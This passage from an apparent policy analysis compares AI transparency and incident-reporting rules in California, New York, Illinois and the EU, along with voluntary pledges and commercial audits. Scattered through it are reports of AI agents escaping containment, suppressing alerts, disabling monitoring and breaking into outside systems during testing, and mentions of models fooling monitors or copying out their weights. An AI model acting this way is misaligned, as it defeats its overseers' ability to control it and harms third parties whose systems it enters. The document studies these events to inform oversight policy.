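The exemption does not stop providers from publishing incidents themselves. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping containment, and that other companies may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. In early October, OpenAI announced that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That sounds closer to the fourth definition than the Hugging Face attack does. If OpenAI also reported it to the state, that report is confidential.

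### Protection for staff

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A provider may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This demanding standard helps employees who cannot see the company's internal messages about them.

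Large providers must also run an internal channel through which these employees can make reports anonymously. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with a director or officer accused in it.

SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover employees' reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. The new protections would not cover a report to METR, even from a safety researcher, although older California whistleblower law still applies.

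### The first year

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks, and OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May partly to explain how its practices fit the California law. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and so the law, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked mainly bad press. Now an accusation can lead to a penalty, which gives outsiders a reason to compare each release with the framework line by line.

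California's largest case so far concerns the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide information. The California Department of Justice's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said the state was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued on 16 November.

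The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The unfair-competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so Bonta can argue that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive even if the attack was not a reportable incident. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. But the state is also asking the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations, while under SB 53 it could seek only fines.

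The complaint's most important allegation for disclosure, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The allegation is untested, and the two figures may rest on different definitions of losing control. OpenAI told Boone that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack.

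Critics had expected enforcement to depend on events like this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Hugging Face, an outside victim, reported this failure, but one that harmed no outsider could easily go unnoticed.

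The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should put SB 53 into practice, six days before Bonta sued. Singer and colleagues read the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. The state still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The report also recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, a need that is hard to dispute after the Hugging Face attack.

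The report's "verify" half is more a plan than a description of current practice, since SB 53 gives no agency a routine duty to inspect providers. Its contributors have practical knowledge of the subject. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, while a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves are also relevant when judging the report's advice on how strictly to treat those companies.

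Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong. By September, Pho reported, he was arguing that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

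On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. California has also passed a law creating state-approved auditors and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Moses notes that neither law requires a provider to have an audit.

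### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
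| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

New York's threshold for large providers is also $500 million in yearly revenue, and its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has already opened registration for these companies. SB 53 does not create a register, so California has to work out which companies have trained a large enough model.

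The 72-hour deadline would give officials much more time to act, but only on incidents that the law covers and the provider has noticed.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier providers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law revives the audit requirement that California's legislators dropped, and starts it two years earlier than they had planned. Providers generally sell the same models across the country, so an audit done for Illinois could uncover problems that affect users everywhere. Its usefulness to those users will depend on what the auditors can see and how much of their findings becomes public.

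### Models used only inside the company

A provider can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. California's release reports do not cover this period, which is why the confidential internal-use summaries matter. New York requires similar summaries every quarter. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 does not specify what a provider should disclose about internal use, and propose a list of questions to fill the gap.

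They focus on models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. A faulty or compromised model in such a role could insert a security flaw into the company's code or spoil its successor's training data. The definition includes models that are also available to the public, because many of them also do safety-critical work inside the company.

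The proposed questions cover four areas:

- **Capabilities:** How does the internal model relate to the public ones, how does it score on tests of AI research ability, and what share of the company's internal computing does it use?
- **Use:** What tasks does it do, and does it typically work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- **Safeguards:** How does the company monitor the model, and has it tested whether the model can consistently fool the monitors?
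- **Governance:** Who has access, which uses does the company prohibit, and how does it respond to worrying behaviour?

Charnock and colleagues accept that answering every question would be a burden, so they pick four priorities. A provider should say which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it will respond to them, how the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, and what safeguards it uses. It should also disclose what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how. This proportion is the most revealing of the disclosures because outsiders can follow it over time. If it fell from 90% to 20% in a year, they would know that AI was increasingly shaping its successors without human review, even without knowing what the changes were.

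One proposal is for providers to publish a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A section in the system card would be easier to produce, but it would leave out work unconnected to a particular release and would stop if the company stopped publishing cards. To save effort, providers could publish a redacted version of the summary they already send to California under SB 53. A fixed schedule is also easier to enforce than one based on "significant" changes, which leaves the company to judge significance. SB 53's three-month schedule is a little weaker than it looks, since a provider can replace it with another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing.

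Some objections to disclosure are serious. Disclosing a sudden rise in the computing power a company devotes to internal research could alert competitors to a new project and push them to speed up their own. Details of a monitoring system could help attackers, or the model itself, evade it. Charnock and colleagues intended their split between public summaries and confidential details for such information. They are less worried about companies describing how they train models to behave well, because this generally does not reveal specific weaknesses.

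A company may avoid looking closely at its own practices if it would have to disclose what it found. Confidential reviews reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the company may still fear the regulator's reaction. Requiring companies to disclose whether they ran a particular check, as well as what they found, would make deliberate ignorance easier to spot.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but they think providers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. The allegations against OpenAI make this look optimistic. A company could mislead readers without writing anything false, by disclosing a third of its incidents and letting readers assume that these are most of them. Letting outsiders examine the models is a partial remedy. METR was able to examine the strongest internal models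 of four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for a published risk report, the first such comparison across companies.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord is not limited to far more powerful future systems.

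The White House announced the first firm dates on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may not know at first what it has to check.

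The December deadline is also for hiring an auditor, not finishing an audit. A company could meet the deadline by signing and announcing a contract, without telling the public anything new about its security or testing. To judge the arrangement, outsiders would need to know at least who the auditor is, what the audit covers, who pays for it, and whether the auditor can publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

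The commitments are voluntary, so courts cannot enforce them and agencies cannot fine companies that miss deadlines. The government can still put pressure on companies as a large customer and through its control of exports. But the precedent is discouraging, since most companies that made a security pledge to the Biden administration had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

State law could make the new promises slightly easier to enforce. A large provider that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor for catastrophic risks would probably be making a misleading statement under SB 53. California's case against OpenAI also relies on the idea that public assurances about safety can deceive people. But a company that admitted missing the deadline would not be liable under either law.

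### Federal bills and the future of state laws

Congress could replace the state laws with a national standard, or override them without putting anything in their place. The Senate rejected the second option in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, an executive order called for a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court, and Moses lists California's among the targets. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example because it forces companies to speak.

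SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Singer and colleagues wrote that the federal government was grappling with the same questions as California. They hope the state's experience will inform federal policy. A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned against simply copying SB 53 into federal law because it lacks verification. A national law that matched California's and blocked stricter ones would also prevent Illinois's audits from starting.

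Agreement on the broad outline of a law may not be enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, another Washington think tank, finds that American states and foreign governments still disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover. It warns that such details have often held up legislation. SB 53 shows why definitions matter, since OpenAI's duty to report an attack by hundreds of AI agents depended on a few words about death or injury in the law's definition of an incident.

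California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a provider and a federal body. The contract exception could matter for secret government work, because a federal agency might be able to word a contract to keep information from the state.

The law also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own, if that standard is at least as strict. The federal standard can be a guidance document as well as a statute. A provider that chose to follow it and then failed to meet it would break California law, so a federal guideline with no penalties of its own could become enforceable in California.

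## What does European Union law require?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives its regulator, the AI Office, far more information about frontier models than California's officials receive under SB 53. It guarantees the public less than SB 53 does, because most of what providers report stays confidential. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has been able to demand documents, test models and fine providers since 2 August 2026.

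The Act covers any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the Act's term for frontier models, have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of those rules, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

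### Who receives what

Article 53 of the Act requires providers to prepare different information for different readers. The AI Office can ask for technical documentation on the model's design and training. For models with systemic risk, this documentation also covers the provider's evaluations, their results and the arrangements for adversarial testing. Companies that build the model into their own products receive information that should explain its abilities and limits well enough for them to integrate it and meet their own legal duties. Providers must also publish a summary of the content used for training.

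Providers have to cover adversarial testing only in the documentation for the AI Office. The annex on what product builders receive lists items such as acceptable uses, input formats and the licence, but not attack success rates or security controls. A bank that wanted to know how often attackers got past a safeguard would have to negotiate with the provider for that information.

The public summary mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a provider used their work, but many providers have published only a sketchy version or none, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (March 2026) reports an official's complaint that larger providers had hesitated to share information, including this summary.

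Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Most of the detail on how to do this is in a voluntary code of practice rather than in the Act. The table combines the Act's duties with those in the code.

| Information | AI Office | Companies building on the model | Public |
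|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request | No | No |
| Abilities, limits and integration | On request | Yes | No |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework (code) | In full | Published summary | Summary, if necessary |
| Model Report (code) | In full | Published summary | Summary, if necessary |
| Serious incidents | Yes | No | No |

### Who signed the code

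The Commission published the code in July 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is the best-known provider that refused to sign.

Meta still has to obey the Act, and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it does. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and will need to answer in more detail. A provider that refuses to sign therefore still can't keep secrets from the regulator, but it isn't bound by the code's specific promises, such as its reporting deadlines, and its compliance is harder to predict.

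### What a Model Report contains

Under the safety chapter, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report on each new model with systemic risk. The report must include all evaluation results that help explain the model's systemic risks. It must also describe the tasks, the scoring, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and any comparison with human performance. The signatory must compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully brought out.

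The provider must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these to see what the tests looked like and whether the scoring was sensible, but five samples are unlikely to include rare failures. Suppose 10 of 500 attacks succeeded, as in the invented example at the beginning. Five random samples would have about a 10% chance of including a successful attack, and officials would need about 100 samples for a 90% chance. The code partly solves this problem by requiring providers to add any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and to supply a much larger random sample if the AI Office asks.

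In its Model Report, the provider must describe each safeguard, explain why it is robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks, and state its limitations. The code sets no maximum attack success rate, so each provider proposes its own standard. But the provider must define measurable levels of risk in its safety framework, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also state in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold. This would address Mowshowitz's complaint about missing thresholds, although perhaps only the regulator would see the information.

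#### Security

Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The outside attackers it names must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company, which makes it close to the cybercrime syndicate at SL3 on RAND's scale.

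The goal must also cover insiders, which the code defines to include senior managers, researchers and AI models that try to copy themselves out. Anthropic has signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes many of these insiders. The company may have given the AI Office a broader goal, or may think its existing controls on insiders are enough. Outsiders cannot tell, because the code does not require providers to publish the goal.

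The Model Report must describe all the security measures and how they meet the goal. The code lists default controls, including a register of every stored copy of the weights, alerts when somebody copies them to an unmanaged device, and background checks on people who might gain access. A provider can use a different control if it explains to the AI Office how that control achieves the same purpose. A provider following the code must therefore give a firmer answer about background checks than Google does in its public framework.

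A model is exempt from these security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is reasonable where the risk is theft of the model, since a thief could download the better one instead. But the provider must still protect its customers' data, which data-protection law covers separately.

#### Decisions and outside reviews

The report must explain how the provider decided to go ahead with the model and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The code also asks companies to divide responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risks. In its recommended structure, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. Meta's Chief AI Officer, who approves releases and oversees the risk assessments behind them, would not fit this structure. Signatories can use a different structure,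 but then they lose the presumption that their arrangements are adequate.

Providers must have independent evaluators test the model unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and explain any failure to find an evaluator. The Model Report must include the evaluators' available reports and any from outside security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. These reports help regulators check the provider's summary against the original findings, though a restrictive contract could still keep them out of the Model Report. The evaluators decide whether to make their findings public.

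### No redactions for the regulator

Providers must give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report, unless national security law requires redactions. This exception could matter for American providers, because it covers any national security law that applies to a signatory of the code, not just European law. Providers must also give the office their full safety framework within five business days of approving it, whereas California receives no unredacted copy of the published frameworks unless it investigates.

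The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the AI Office thinks a provider is acting in good faith, it can allow a delay of up to 15 business days. In that case, the provider must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the risks. The full test results and security measures can come later, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before officials see them.

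Providers must update the report when something materially undermines their case for release. They must update it at least every six months for their most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must do a new assessment before the changed model goes on sale. This addresses a weakness of system cards, which may describe a version of the model that the provider later altered.

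In every Model Report to the AI Office, the provider must also outline how it expects to develop the model over the following six months, how the new versions may differ, and which safeguards it plans to add. Competitors would value this information, which helps explain why the code combines unredacted reporting with strict confidentiality.

A company does not have to write a Model Report for a model it never puts on the market, however widely its staff use it. When a company releases a model, the report must cover how the model has been used, including to build or evaluate other models, but by then the internal use may have gone on for months.

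### Deadlines for incidents

Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report soon after learning that their model was involved in a serious incident, with a deadline that depends on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
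| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report an incident once a link between its model and the harm is reasonably likely. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

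These rules are much broader than SB 53's, which do not require a provider to report a theft of weights that injures nobody. There is some doubt about how far they extend, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the code says the Act's definitions take priority over its own. A provider could argue that a theft with no further consequences is not legally a serious incident, although that would be a strange position for a company that had signed up to the five-day deadline.

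These deadlines also run from discovery. For the Hugging Face attack, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July 2026, 12 days after the attack peaked. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act.

### What providers must publish

Under Measure 10.2 of the code, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The provider makes the initial decision about whether publication is necessary. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and of the safety and security measures. Providers may remove anything that would weaken those measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

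The chapter sets no deadline for publishing the summaries. Unlike SB 53, it does not require providers to mark what they have removed or say why. Providers need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to one they have already assessed. A provider might therefore give the AI Office every result from its jailbreak tests and tell the public only that its safeguards performed well.

In practice, European readers can learn more than this from the frameworks and release reports that providers publish under California law. Providers may also publish the full Model Report, and the code lists a public link as one way of delivering it to the AI Office.

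### The Commission's powers

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models on the market before that date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose late or thin documentation drew criticism in 2025, both came out early enough to qualify for the later deadline.

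The Commission can now use three main powers. First, it can request documents and information. Each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Second, it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or the Act's panel of scientific experts raises an alert. Third, it can require a provider to fix a problem, reduce a risk or, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw the model.

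Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also fine providers for answering its questions inaccurately or refusing it access to a model, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate even when they believe the model is safe.

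WSGR Data Advisor reports that the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. These can get answers faster than a formal case, but the public may never hear about them.

#### Access to the model

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out what an evaluation can involve. The Commission can demand the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and more. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but the provider may not impose technical limits that seriously obstruct it.

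The Commission can tell a provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation limits this power to what is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If a provider could read the test questions, it might train the model to answer them or add a filter for those attacks. But logs help security teams notice intruders, so the Commission would be wise to keep its own logs while the provider's are off.

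The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate AI models. When judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible but may be awkward in practice, because many people who know how to attack frontier models have worked with the companies that make them. The regulation does not ban such experts outright. The provider can object to an appointment, and the experts must keep what they see confidential.

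In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening a formal case. This requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects and initial evidence of a breach. In an ordinary case, a provider accused of breaking the rules gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages.

It is unclear whether the Commission has enough staff to use these powers well. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, points out that the most demanding duties still rest on providers' own declarations. Even an unredacted report is the provider's account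 of itself. The letter's signatories, who include several civil-society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### The first requests and possible cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how providers stop people or AI systems from stealing models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

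Virkkunen did not name the companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A provider that received no request may therefore still have the Commission's attention, and a request is not evidence of a breach.

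The Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into outside organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily but that the AI Office found them insufficient. According to Uuk, a Commission spokesperson said the questions concerned the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies faced these detailed questions even though they had signed the code.

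In September, a Commission spokesperson pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 6 December, it had opened no formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

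Any case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Both sets of incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers think this puts them outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risks during internal research. The code supports a broad reading of the Act's duties, because signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But the code is a voluntary aid to complying with the Act and cannot extend it. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for an agent running on a model that was already on sale.

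The companies could also object that the incidents happened before the Commission gained its powers on 2 August. But the underlying duties already applied to new models, and the Commission could examine whether the companies' current risk assessments and security are adequate. If it decides it cannot act on the tests at all, the EU's strongest disclosure powers will have a large gap in the period when a provider knows least about its new model.

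### What confidentiality leaves for outsiders

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies it to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, source code and information whose release could harm an investigation or public security. Officials may request only the information they strictly need, and must protect it against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. The same rules cover Model Reports and incident reports sent under the code.

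Article 78 binds the people who receive the information, not the provider, so a company cannot truthfully cite it as the reason for refusing to publish its own test results.

Confidentiality also has limits. In a formal case, Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission require a company to justify its claim of secrecy for each document or passage, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it has removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret where there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a chance to object. The accused provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read other companies' documents in full, but may not show them to their client.

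A citizen who wants to know how well a model withstands attacks can read the provider's published summaries and whatever the Commission announces. Journalists can also request documents that the Commission holds under the EU's general law on access to documents, which is open to EU citizens and residents. The law has exceptions for commercial interests, investigations and public security, so a request for a whole Model Report will probably fail. A request for the number of incident reports received, or for a redacted letter, has a better chance. The Commission must consider releasing the parts of a document that no exception covers. It must also give reasons for a refusal, and the journalist can challenge that refusal.

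The code offers researchers a more promising route. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, unless a model is similarly safe to an earlier one. The access must cover a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and may not retaliate against evaluators for their tests or findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. A signatory can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days after it learns of them.

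This gives selected evaluators much of the protection that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, but it does not cover researchers who test a model without an invitation. It also covers only access to the models, so the code would not have entitled METR to the internal OpenAI transcripts it needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool that staff can use to report concerns. The code mentions not punishing people who report systemic risks to the authorities, but only as one example of a healthy company culture, which is weaker than a promise not to punish them.

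Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission through a dedicated channel if they think its provider has broken the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before dropping the case. A company could use this channel if a provider refused to explain a model's known limits. It would need a contractual right to see the results of the provider's adversarial tests of its own safeguards.

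## What do contracts, technical standards and international pledges add?

Few business customers have a contractual right to see the results of a provider's adversarial tests. The standard contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI deal mainly with the personal data customers send them. A customer can learn a fair amount about how the provider handles that data if it asks for the relevant documents and agrees to keep them confidential.

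### Reports and certificates

The most informative document is usually a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, then gives an opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists any cases where they didn't. Every report covers security, but the company chooses whether to add subjects such as confidentiality or privacy, and which products to include. OpenAI's Type II report, according to an older description by the company, covered the API and three ChatGPT products for workplaces and universities.

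ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls and reviews them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The certificate itself is brief, so a buyer should also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company adopted and explains why it excluded others.

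ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. Anthropic describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for AI governance. Auditors examine how a company assesses and manages the risks of its AI systems, but they do not attack the models. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, but customers could not tell from it that the platforms of Anthropic's contractors lacked biological-weapons filters. Those platforms may have been outside the certificate's scope.

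Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, the part of its standard contract on personal data, promises a yearly penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break into the systems that process customer data. It also promises a summary of the test on request. The testers look for ways into servers and accounts, so they could miss jailbreaks entirely.

| Document | Subject | Examiner | Period | Main gap |
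|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of controls | Accounting firm | One date | Whether the controls work in practice |
| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation of controls | Accounting firm | Usually 3 to 12 months | Products and subjects the company left out |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Management of information security | Certification body | Three years, with yearly audits | Strength of each control |
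| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management of AI risks | Certification body | Three years, with yearly audits | How any model behaves under attack |
| Penetration test summary | Weaknesses in systems holding customer data | Outside testers | One test, yearly at Anthropic | The detailed findings, and jailbreaks |

Anthropic holds all three kinds of SOC 2 and ISO credential for its commercial products, but its public list doesn't state their auditor, scope or period. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 and three related standards on cloud security and privacy. A buyer has to request the documents to find out how much they cover.

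A hospital buying an AI assistant should also check who signed the supplier's audit reports and certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and steering customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may be liable. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The clients named in that article are smaller software companies rather than frontier providers, but a hospital may well buy its assistant from a smaller company that builds on another provider's model.

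### Breach notices, subcontractors and audits

Anthropic promises to notify a customer within 48 hours of learning about a breach that affects the customer's personal data. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since January 2026, promises notice "without undue delay" but gives no number of hours. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require its own suppliers to report even a suspected incident within 48 hours, which gives customers a good argument for asking OpenAI for the same deadline. OpenAI's definition of a breach is broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because it expressly includes breaches at subcontractors and others acting for the company, while Anthropic's refers to "a breach of Anthropic's security".

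Neither contract's notification clause would require the provider to tell customers that a thief had copied the model's weights or that a safeguard had failed, as long as no personal data was affected. If Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview breach is right, the company owed its customers no notice under this clause.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish lists of "subprocessors", the subcontractors that handle customers' personal data. An Anthropic customer has 15 days to object to a new one, and silence counts as consent. If the customer objects, both sides must look for a solution in good faith. OpenAI allows 30 days, and if an objection remains unresolved, the customer can end the affected contract and recover prepaid fees. The lists don't have to include suppliers that never touch customer data, so they would probably have left out the labelling companies.

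Customers may also audit the provider, normally once a year and at their own expense. Anthropic and the customer must first agree on the audit's scope. OpenAI permits audits to the extent that data-protection law requires them and, where the law allows, may offer a summary of its existing audit reports instead. Anthropic's customers may use the results only to meet their own regulatory duties and to check compliance with the addendum, while OpenAI treats the results as its own confidential information.

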